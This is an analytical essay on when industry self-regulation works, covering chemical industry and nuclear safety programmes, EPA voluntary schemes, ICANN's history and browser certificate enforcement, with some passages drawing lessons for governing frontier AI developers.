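King and Lenox thought that independent checks might fix the programme. The industry was moving towards them too. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. In 2005 the association began requiring members to get certified by outside auditors, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

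The new requirement created a second natural experiment. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found the same for accidents in a sample of 1,460 plants.

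These auditors certified that a company had a process for setting goals and reviewing its progress. They did not certify its emissions, so a heavy polluter could pass. Changes in the law also make the result harder to interpret. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so non-members had to do most of the same things. There may also have been a small benefit that was not statistically discernible.

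Plants with audited management systems have sometimes been cleaner. Potoski and Prakash, whose theory of green clubs treats outside audits as essential, found in 2005 that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their emissions more than uncertified plants did. That same year, King and two colleagues found no such link. An audit can show outsiders whether a company met the standard, but it cannot make up for a standard that requires too little.

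The programme is still running, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 member facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members over the same years, nobody can tell how much of that fall, if any, is due to Responsible Care.

### Nuclear power and the inspectors' private grades

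In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict government rules, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, Rees considered it a surprising success. His title refers to the risk that an accident at one company's reactor could close everyone's.

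The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), drew on Rees's work to describe how INPO operated. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About 20 inspectors spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks preparing and reviewing their findings. A third of the team were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common in government inspectorates.

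Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities privately and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO praised only the plants with a 1. About 40% of plants earned a 1, 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

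The industry's mutual insurer could also look at the grades at least once a year, and it charged well-graded plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had found equivalent oversight, and it would probably have faced losing its cover. No utility had tried to leave. The insurer therefore made INPO membership voluntary in name only, whereas chemical companies faced no gatekeeper of this kind.

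Besides the insurer, INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them when it found serious problems at a particular plant. From December 1984 onwards, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy the inspectors, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Philadelphia Electric accepted burdens that it had tried to avoid, but INPO needed the NRC to close the plant.

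According to the oil spill commission, the industry's emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and its rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But every utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this makes programmes that nearly all firms join at once hard to evaluate. The disaster itself and the government's response could have produced much of the improvement. The evidence for INPO is a well-documented account of how it worked, without statistical tests like those done on Responsible Care.

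Safety also saved utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho, in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), that an emergency shutdown costs a utility roughly $10 million in recovery work. Camacho also describes 1998 MIT research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Once utilities had been shown how to do what INPO asked, much of it was therefore in their own interest.

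Critics complained that the regulator relied too much on INPO. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a Washington watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that his agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry could be impartial. The Peach Bottom case answers some of this criticism, but it does not show how many lesser problems INPO treated too leniently, which is hard to find out because the grades are secret.

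The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reported that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. The NRC is reducing its oversight, as the White House instructed, and its chair has justified fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO helped build that culture under close NRC oversight. If the NRC relaxes that oversight because INPO has succeeded, newcomers will have less reason to join, much as the European plastics and paper agreements weakened the threat that had produced them.

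Electric utilities have also tried self-regulation without a regulator to enforce it. They opposed government rules on coal ash, the toxic residue from coal-fired power stations, and offered a voluntary action plan instead, and the EPA held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and spilled more than a billion gallons of coal ash over the surrounding county. Regulation might not have prevented the spill, but this is a clear case of a voluntary plan forestalling a law and then failing to prevent the harm.

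### Pressure from officials

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, companies could earn lower penalties by finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. The violations they reported were mostly minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions, so a company's decision to take part was a poor predictor of its later behavior.

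Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators were inspecting them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. The second finding seems to contradict the idea that companies regulate themselves because they fear the state. A company that commits itself only when officials threaten it may mainly want the officials to go away, and may lose interest once they do. Alternatively, companies that volunteered without being threatened may have been more willing from the start, in which case the threat itself did no damage.

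Either way, the two findings suggest that steadily inspecting every company does more good than threatening one company when it signs. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Self-regulation was therefore least reliable at the facilities where the public most needed it, and they concluded that it could not replace ordinary enforcement.

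In 1991 the EPA launched a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that signed up received public recognition, and those that missed the targets faced no penalty.

Researchers still disagree about whether the programme worked. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants cut their toxic releases by more than non-participants, although they fell short of the programme's goals. Innes and Sam (2008) also judged it effective. An earlier study by Gamper-Rabindran alone and one by Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found little evidence that it reduced emissions. The programme's effect is hard to isolate because it measured reductions from a baseline three years before its launch, so a company that cleaned up in 1989 had made progress towards the target before it promised anything.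 Federal law was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. As with the countries that removed their currency restrictions before signing a treaty, much of the change that a pledge appears to cause may have happened before the pledge was made.

Vidovic and Khanna contrast the American approach with those of Japan and Europe, where the policymaking process lets regulators persuade companies to join by threatening stricter rules. In Mexico, companies with a certificate of good conduct could delay inspections and possible fines. That gives a company a solid reason to sign up, but only if the inspections are a real burden.

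### Adding other seats to the table

Trade associations wrote the rules in the cases described so far. A multistakeholder arrangement might do better, because campaigners and technical experts could insist on stricter standards. In 2020 MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at a Harvard Law School clinic, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 international multistakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies in fields such as forestry and palm oil. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had not held companies to account for abuses, protected people's rights or given victims a remedy, but had been useful for building trust and sharing knowledge.

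The review blamed this mainly on an imbalance of power. Companies had money and staff and could credibly threaten to leave, while the workers and communities the standards were supposed to protect seldom had seats on the governing boards. Many initiatives also had weak monitoring and poor complaint procedures. MSI Integrity did not want governments to treat these initiatives as a substitute for law.

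Defenders of these initiatives reply that the founders meant them to work alongside the law, often in countries with weak enforcement, and that it is unfair to fault the initiatives for lacking a state's powers. They also point to improvements on particular farms and in particular forests. The review is strongest on how the initiatives were designed and run, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether the same companies would have behaved worse without them. Its argument about power is still persuasive, because a body that companies can leave will struggle to demand anything they strongly dislike.

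### Features that went with real change

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed what effective programmes have in common: pressure from campaigners or government, clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. Responsible Care had a forum from the beginning and added outside checks later, but it never faced much pressure. The table compares the cases on features like these.

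| Feature | Where it went with change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts inspect the work itself | INPO's visits to every reactor site | Responsible Care's auditors examined management systems, and Vidovic and colleagues found no effect on emissions |
| Someone outside the industry can impose a large penalty | The NRC's closure of Peach Bottom | Short and Toffel found less follow-through when an explicit threat came before the promise |
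| Officials inspect the whole industry closely | Facilities in Short and Toffel's study | Companies with poor records were still less likely to follow through |
| The rule also serves the company | Fewer reactor shutdowns and fewer chemical accidents | Companies might have done much of it anyway |
| A few firms share one reputation | The 26 nuclear utilities | Chemical companies shared a reputation too, and their pollution did not fall any faster for joining |

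AI developers have some of these features. There are even fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities, and the public may well blame all of them for a disaster that one of them causes. They also know far more about their products than officials do, which was a large part of the case for INPO. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew on nuclear power and aviation to advise AI industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and argued that such bodies can put developers' expertise to good use. But they chose two industries in which industry bodies had been key to improving safety, and a voluntary body for AI developers might turn out to be more like Responsible Care.

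The nuclear utilities also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because regulation limited competition between them. So a utility could lend its engineers to inspect another company's reactor without losing customers. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could easily copy this, since visiting inspectors might learn a rival's trade secrets. AI developers would have the same worry, probably a greater one, if a competitor's engineers examined an unreleased model.

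No US agency can inspect a frontier developer and shut down its operations the way the NRC can close a reactor. An AI version of INPO could grade its members and embarrass their chief executives, but it would have no such regulator to turn to if a member ignored it.

Developers and governments also have no agreed measure of how safe a model is. INPO could count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and the EPA could count pounds of a named chemical. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required both members and non-members to report their releases every year, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves and change them as their models improve. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell if a pledge on AI safety were achieving as little as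 Responsible Care did on pollution.

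## Who stood behind the internet's self-governing bodies?

The internet is the best-known example of a global technology run largely by private bodies. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* reports that Milton Mueller, a professor who took part in many of the events in the internet's history, thinks this history should make people slower to assume that state control is the best answer to worries about AI.

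Mueller sees the history as one of private self-government. In a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), the policy group he runs, he said that the people who built and used the internet wanted institutions not organised around nation-states. Others see state power throughout that history. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2004 that powerful governments still set the terms of global regulation and use private bodies as their agents when it suits them. In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attributed online order to governments' power to coerce people and companies on their own territory. Raustiala (2023), in *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, offered a third account, in which the US government first delegated power to a private body and later deliberately gave it up.

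One way to choose between these accounts is to ask, at each step, whether a government could have overruled the private body and whether it did.

### Standards without votes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It has no members, only participants, who speak for themselves and not for their employers. Since 1992 its motto has been that it rejects "kings, presidents and voting" and believes in "rough consensus and running code".

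Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explained that the chair of a working group looks for objections more than for support. Asking whether everyone likes a design will produce a long list of complaints, so the chair asks whether anyone cannot live with it, and why. If someone points out a technical flaw, the group must either change the design or explain why the flaw is worth accepting. It might, for example, keep a clumsy protocol because engineers have already written and tested a lot of code for something similar. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees, and the objector can appeal.

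The chair sometimes asks each side to hum to gauge support, but the hum is supposed to start a discussion, not settle it. By Resnick's reasoning, a majority of a hundred to five is not enough if the five have found a problem that nobody has answered. Five supporters can even prevail over a hundred opponents if the group has dealt with every objection the hundred raised. If two factions merely drop their objections to each other's proposals, they have not reached consensus, because the problems they objected to remain. Resnick was partly describing an ideal, and he wrote because he thought the IETF was drifting towards majority voting.

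The US government paid for much of the early research, and its defence research agency, DARPA, managed the internet until the early 1980s. But IETF standards don't need any official's approval, and companies adopt them mainly because products that don't follow them may not work with other companies' products. The IETF is therefore the strongest example for Mueller's argument. It also has little that a government could seize, since anyone can read and use a published standard.

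### The list at the top

Governments have more to seize in the domain name system, because it depends on a single list. Every computer on the internet has a number, and the system translates names such as icann.org into those numbers. The names form a hierarchy, with top-level domains such as .com, .org and .fr at the top. The list of these top-level domains is a file called the root zone.

In 1998 thirteen root servers held the list of top-level domains, according to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from an agency of the US Commerce Department. A company called Network Solutions ran the main server and copied its changes to the other twelve every day. Almost everyone has a reason to rely on the same list, because if two rival lists were in use, the same name could lead to two different places. Whoever can edit the shared list therefore decides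 whether a new top-level domain exists for most of the world.

Jon Postel, a computer scientist, had looked after the internet's names and numbers since he was a graduate student. People called this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), although it was more a job than an organization. Postel had a lot of freedom, but he worked under contracts with the US Defense Department. Network Solutions, which registered names in .com, .net and .org, worked under an agreement with another US agency.

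This informal system struggled once domain names became valuable. In 1996 Postel proposed up to 150 new top-level domains, and many engineers objected. IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit, then set up a committee that proposed seven, but businesses complained that engineers dominated the committee. In July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatize the system.

In late January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of eight of the other root servers and asked them to take their list from his computer instead of from Network Solutions. They did, but US officials told him to reverse the change, and he complied, saying it had been a test. Goldsmith and Wu put particular weight on this episode because they think it settled who had the final authority. But Postel had also redirected most of the root servers with an email, which no official could have done as easily.

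That June, the Commerce Department invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to manage names and numbers. It wanted the corporation to be based in the United States and to have an international board. Governments could advise but not take part in management, and the department rejected suggestions that the United Nations should run the system. The United States would give up its oversight by 30 September 2000.

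IANA submitted a proposal for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) on 2 October 1998, and the government responded less than three weeks later (Burr, 1998, *Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN)*). Mueller told Hendrix (2025, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*) that Postel had chosen the first board members somewhat secretly. Critics, including Mueller, wanted elections. The Commerce Department sided with the critics and approved ICANN on the understanding that it would create a membership with some say over the board. ICANN delayed, held an election in which several of its critics won seats, and then abolished elections.

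The US government chose ICANN's legal form, its country and its job, which supports Drezner. But ICANN evaded one of the government's main conditions and kept its contract, so it was not a very obedient agent. Its founding also does not quite fit the shadow of hierarchy as the bargaining models describe it, because the government already had control and was offering to give it up, rather than threatening to take control if private parties failed to act.

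The Commerce Department did not give up its oversight of ICANN on time. In 2002 ICANN's president called the experiment in self-governance a failure and asked governments to rescue it. The department kept renewing ICANN's contract and kept the final say over changes to the root zone.

### The .xxx domain

A company called ICM Registry wanted to run a top-level domain for pornography, .xxx. ICANN turned it down in 2000, and ICM applied again in 2004. Becky Burr, who had handled ICANN's founding for the government, now negotiated for ICM. The rules required ICM to represent a clearly defined community, and outside evaluators thought it did not. On 1 June 2005 ICANN's board nevertheless voted six to three to negotiate a contract with ICM.

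Governments advised the board through a committee, and the board could reject their advice if it gave reasons. When several governments complained about .xxx in July, the US representative replied that they had already had several opportunities to raise the issue.

A month later the United States changed its position. Conservative Christian groups had organised a campaign, and the Commerce Department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails. On 11 August the assistant secretary responsible, Michael Gallagher, asked ICANN to allow more time for objections. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he stopped short of urging it to reject the domain.

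Officials went further in private. The Internet Governance Project's *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006), by Mueller's group, analyses some of their emails, which ICM obtained. In June a senior adviser asked colleagues for talking points on why the department supported .xxx. After August, officials telephoned other governments and urged them to write to ICANN against it. They had also persuaded news organizations to remove references to the department's role in approving new domains. Officials blacked out so much of the material that it does not show who changed the policy or why.

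ICANN's board rejected a draft contract for .xxx by nine votes to five in 2006 and the application itself by the same margin in 2007. ICM took the case to an independent panel of three arbitrators. Their declaration, which ICANN (2016) later filed as evidence in another dispute, mentions signs that the Commerce Department would have kept .xxx out of the root zone if it disagreed with ICANN's approval. Other governments could object by letter, but only the United States could keep a domain out of the root zone.

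The panel ruled for ICM by two to one in February 2010. TheDomains' *Report finds against ICANN in denying the .XXX extension* (2010) quotes the panel's finding that the US government and other influential governments had pressed the board to reconsider a question it had already decided. The ruling was only advisory, as Tonkin (2010) told colleagues in *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx*. ICANN (2010) acted on some of the findings that June without saying whether it agreed with them, and approved .xxx in March 2011. US officials disliked the decision but let it stand.

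Drezner's account explains 2005 well, since ICANN, a private body, stopped and reconsidered soon after the government behind it objected. It is less clear that US pressure caused the eventual rejection. Brazil, Denmark, Sweden and Australia had their own concerns, support within the pornography industry was weakening, and several directors feared that ICANN would end up policing content. The 2011 approval is better evidence for Mueller, because a private appeals process prevailed over governments' objections. But it prevailed only because the United States chose not to use its power over the root.

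### The fight at the United Nations

The dispute came at an awkward time for the United States, during the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Many governments asked why a Californian non-profit under contract to one country should make policy for everybody. Some argued that only states had the right to make public policy for the internet.

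The United States refused to give up its role, and the summit could not agree on an alternative. Instead, the summit created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy but do not make decisions. It also endorsed a definition of internet governance that gave each group its own role. Mueller reads this definition as reserving public policy for states.

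Mueller dates the word "multistakeholder" to this fight. He says nobody used it when ICANN was founded, though people often spoke of "privatization". Between 2002 and 2005, ICANN's defenders borrowed the word from UN summits, where it appealed to governments and campaigners. He thinks it concealed ICANN's most radical feature, that private parties made the decisions and governments only advised. He calls it "a longer, uglier word for pluralism" and complains that any organization can claim it by inviting enough people, regardless of who makes the final decisions.

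The UN set up the forum for five years, then extended it by five and later by ten. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the summit and made the forum permanent, but did not give it any power to issue binding rules. A few months earlier, Mueller had told Hendrix that the forum had no real regulatory leverage. CircleID's *Internet Governance*, an opinion article from 2025, says the forum did not resolve the dispute over the American role but credits it with helping people understand how the parts of the internet fit together.

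ICANN survived the summit because a powerful state protected it. The same article says the United States had led Australia, Canada, Japan and the European Union in supporting a private body in the late 1990s, and calls the self-regulation of those years a "veneer" over American oversight. That description is too harsh for ICANN's daily work, most of which it did without asking the US government. But ICANN probably could not have resisted so many governments alone.

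### Giving up the contract

The American position became harder to defend in 2012. At a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, the United States opposed giving governments more control over the internet, while other countries pointed out that the US government already had such control. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American online surveillance. The surveillance did not depend on ICANN, as Mueller acknowledges, but it made the United States look like a poor guardian.

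Early in 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would let its contract with ICANN end, but that it would not accept any plan that handed its role to governments or an intergovernmental organization. That April, Brazil hosted a conference called NETmundial, where governments, companies and campaigners took turns speaking at separate microphones. Mueller considers this the high point of the movement.

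The department also required ICANN to become more accountable before it would end the contract. ICANN had dodged this condition after 1998, but this time its participants negotiated a complete overhaul of its bylaws. One likely reason is that ICANN now wanted something only the government could give. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents argued that President Obama was surrendering the internet to Russia and China. The contract nevertheless ended on 1 October 2016, sixteen years after the original deadline.

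Raustiala asks why a government would permanently give away a valuable power. According to the usual theory of delegation, a government hands work to an agent with more expertise but keeps final control and can change the terms. That explains the 1998 contract but not the 2016 decision to give up control. He argues that the United States did so to keep internet names and numbers away from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, where governments that favoured censorship would have more influence. ICANN became more like a trustee, which holds power for the benefit of others and does not have to obey whoever granted that power.

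This account explains the terms of the handover better than the others do. Engineers and campaigners had wanted the United States to give up its role since 1998, but it did so only when staying was hurting its own policy, and it ruled out the successors it disliked. Drezner could fairly say that a powerful state had again got the outcome it preferred. Mueller's account is still needed to explain why a private body was ready to take over and who did the two years of work on its new rules.

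After Russia invaded Ukraine, ICANN refused to remove Russian domains from the internet, which Mueller cites as a sign that it has used its independence well. This was a mild test, because the request came from Ukraine's government. ICANN has yet to show that it could refuse a determined demand from Washington.

### The sale of .org

ICANN remained subject to American law after the contract ended. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that ran .org, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital. The sale would have given the Internet Society a $1 billion endowment and made the registry a for-profit company with $360 million of debt, though its 2018 revenue was only about $95 million. Many charities use .org, and their supporters protested outside ICANN's offices. Under its contract with the registry, ICANN could refuse the change of ownership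 only on reasonable grounds.

California's attorney general supervises non-profits based in the state, including ICANN. In January 2020 his office demanded information about the sale and, according to ICANN (2020), asked for more time than ICANN's deadline allowed. On 15 April the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the sale and saying he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and non-profits (letter reproduced in OnlineDomain's *California Attorney General slams ICANN, ISOC and PIR*, 2020). ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April.

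In ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the board doubted that the registry could safely carry so much debt, and it did not want an untested company answerable to investors to replace a charity that had run .org for nearly twenty years. It had begun asking the registry hard questions in December, before Becerra's office became involved, so it might have refused the sale anyway. But its decision described his letter at length. Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, wrote that he had "teeth" that the sale's other opponents lacked, because he could take action against ICANN beyond this deal.

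The case closely fits Goldsmith and Wu's argument. Becerra could intervene because ICANN had its offices and charter in California, and he needed neither a contract with ICANN nor control of the root zone. The case is a problem for Raustiala's account, since a trustee that must satisfy a state official is less independent than the 2016 handover suggests, though the federal government did not intervene. Mueller himself counts the affair among ICANN's continuing problems.

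Governments are also making rules for parts of the system. Mueller points to European cybersecurity law, which covers the companies that run and sell domain names, and to American regulators who want a say in how networks route traffic. In 2024 he doubted that anyone could easily repeat the 1998 experiment. Domain names were a new resource over which almost no national government had authority, and ICANN still took more than a decade to become stable. Governments can already exercise authority over AI developers, as the export-control action over Anthropic's models showed.

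## When did internet bodies change what companies did?

ICANN's history is mostly about who controls a shared list. Other internet bodies have tried to make companies accept limits on their own business, which is closer to AI governance. The clearest success involves the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right website.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. To make this possible, a company called a certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the bank controls its web address and signs a digital certificate confirming it. Every browser relies on a list of trusted issuers. If the bank's issuer isn't on the list, the visitor sees a full-page warning instead of the page, and many visitors will leave.

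Issuers have an incentive to skimp on checks. Proper checks cost money, and the website owner who pays for them mostly wants a certificate quickly. The harm from a bad check falls on visitors, who did not choose the issuer. It can also affect visitors to websites that have never dealt with the issuer, because a trusted issuer can generally issue a certificate for any website.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and browser makers, writes the rules for issuers but leaves enforcement to the browser makers. When someone, often an outside researcher, finds a certificate that breaks the rules, the issuer has to explain publicly what went wrong and how it will fix the problem. If a browser maker isn't satisfied, it releases an update that removes the issuer from its list of trusted issuers. Websites that used the issuer must then get certificates elsewhere or lose visitors, so the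 issuer soon loses most of its customers.

### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

In the summer of 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of website certificates, and made false certificates for Google's website and many others. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why Mozilla permanently removed DigiNotar from the issuers its Firefox browser trusts. DigiNotar had discovered some of the false certificates six weeks earlier and hadn't told Mozilla, even though some were for one of Mozilla's own sites. Nobody knew how many false certificates existed. DigiNotar had admitted to more than 200, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates* later put the number above 500. The certificates were also being used in real attacks. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

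Earlier that year another issuer, Comodo, had also issued false certificates, but it kept its place on the list. Mozilla said the difference was that Comodo had contained the problem and reported it immediately. Some commenters on Mozilla's post suspected that Comodo was too big to remove. Others argued that punishing an issuer for an honest report would teach the rest to hide their mistakes.

One reader objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent websites would suffer. A Mozilla developer replied that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That defence is reasonable when users have several browsers to choose from, but weaker when one browser dominates. Mozilla also gave some weight to the Dutch government's judgment. It first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for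 the Dutch state, because Dutch officials believed the attackers hadn't reached them. It ended the exemption when the officials changed their minds after an audit.

Symantec was a much larger issuer that owned several well-known certificate brands. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had issued numerous certificates that broke the Forum's rules, let other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, and known for some time about security problems at those organizations. Google decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018. Symantec would have had to let an independent company issue its certificates while it rebuilt its own systems, but it sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

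Symantec's size seems to have won it better terms. Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, noted that Google's final plan was significantly milder than its first and gave websites more time to switch. But the penalty still ended Symantec's time as a certificate issuer and changed how the business operated. DigiCert (2018) reported that it had replaced all of Symantec's underlying systems and checked every customer again.

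From 12 November 2024, Google's Chrome browser rejected newly issued Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) listed six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress, but did not cite any attack. Certificates issued before the cutoff continued to work until they expired, which gave websites time to move. The following January, Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo, another issuer.

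Symantec and Entrust each gave up a line of business after browser makers enforced a private rule, though no legislature had threatened them. This is a strong case of private governance, but the browser makers have their own interests. Google, for example, also issues certificates.

### When the issuers voted no

The CA/Browser Forum gives issuers a veto, since a new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote and a majority of the browser makers. In 2019 a Google employee proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about one year. At the time, an issuer could use a check up to 825 days old to issue a certificate that lasted another 825 days, so a mistake could survive for four and a half years. The Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven browser makers voted in favour but the issuers voted 20 to 11 against, so the proposal failed.

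Early in 2020 Apple announced that its software would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, starting that September. Helme found in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020* that about a quarter of the leading websites he examined had certificates valid for longer than that. Safari had only about 18% of the browser market, but hardly any website would accept a warning page for that share of its visitors, so an issuer that ignored Apple would have had almost no buyers. In July the Forum adopted Apple's limit as its own rule (Goodwin 2020, *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year*).

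In 2025 Apple proposed reducing the limit on certificate lifespans to 47 days by March 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *Security certificate lifespans to be reduced to 47 days by 2029* (2025). CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 issuers in favour, five abstaining and none against. At least six of the 25 had opposed the much looser one-year limit in 2019. Some may have changed their minds because software can now renew certificates automatically, but they had also seen that their veto had little effect. This arrangement resembles the shadow of hierarchy, except that the party able to impose a rule was a company rather than a government.

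### Do Not Track

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards, began work on a way for people to tell websites not to track them across the internet. A browser would add the number 1 to its requests if the user did not want to be tracked. Websites and advertisers could read the signal easily, but obeying it meant giving up data they used to make money.

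The Federal Trade Commission had urged companies to find a solution. In 2012 its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, said he would support legislation if they had no meaningful standard by the end of the year, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. Pfeifle describes a Senate bill that would have required the commission to write rules. Companies, campaigners and engineers therefore negotiated while they faced possible legislation, much as the European plastics and paper industries had done.

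The talks went badly. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, interviewed six people who had taken part in or followed such negotiations. After more than two years, the group had not settled what "tracking" meant. It had a list of more than 240 issues and could rarely close one without opening others, and its chairs had no clear authority to impose a compromise. Advertisers and privacy researchers disagreed even about technical facts, such as whether replacing a person's identifier with a scrambled code made the data anonymous.

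Since no law applied to tracking, Tene and Hughes concluded that the participants lost nothing by stalling. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part early on, goes further in Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*. He says the prospect of a federal law led advertisers to negotiate, and that when no law came, the long negotiations helped them by making regulation seem unnecessary.

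All six people Tene and Hughes interviewed put much of the blame on Microsoft. In 2012 it decided to turn on the Do Not Track signal by default in Internet Explorer, which had more than half of the desktop browser market. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate because they expected most people to leave the signal off. Their main alliance responded that members did not have to honour a choice made by a browser company, and it withdrew from the talks in September 2013.

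The earlier bargaining model fits both explanations. Suppose a law would cost advertisers 100 and has a 0.4 chance of passing, so they will accept a voluntary cost of up to 40. If one user in ten turns the signal on, honouring it might cost them 10, and they will agree. If a browser turns it on for half of all users, honouring it might cost 50, and they will refuse even though the law is just as likely to pass. If the chance of a law falls to 0.05, they will accept a cost of at most 5, so they will refuse even when only one user in ten turns the signal on.

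Microsoft's decision probably explains why the talks broke down when they did, but it is a poor explanation for why advertisers never adopted the signal afterwards. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015, and the final text told browser makers to leave it off unless the user chose otherwise. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) still reported too little use of the signal and no sign of planned support, and the group closed in January 2019. By then advertisers had little reason to fear a federal law.

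An earlier W3C standard had failed in a similar way. In 2002 the consortium published a format that websites could use to state their privacy policies so that browsers could read them. Internet Explorer, the only major browser to adopt it, blocked some cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors, if a site's stated policy was not good enough. Thousands of websites posted false policies. The browser was acting as a gatekeeper, but it had no way to check whether websites followed the policies they stated.

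Browser makers could have blocked much of the tracking themselves instead of asking advertisers to stop. In February 2013, Mozilla announced that it would block cookies from outside advertisers. Google also made a leading browser, but it earned most of its money from advertising, so it had much less reason to cut off advertisers than to remove a careless certificate issuer.

### The same signal with a law behind it

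A group of publishers, technology companies and campaigners launched Global Privacy Control in 2020. It uses almost the same technique as Do Not Track, with the browser adding a 1 to its requests. But California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal.

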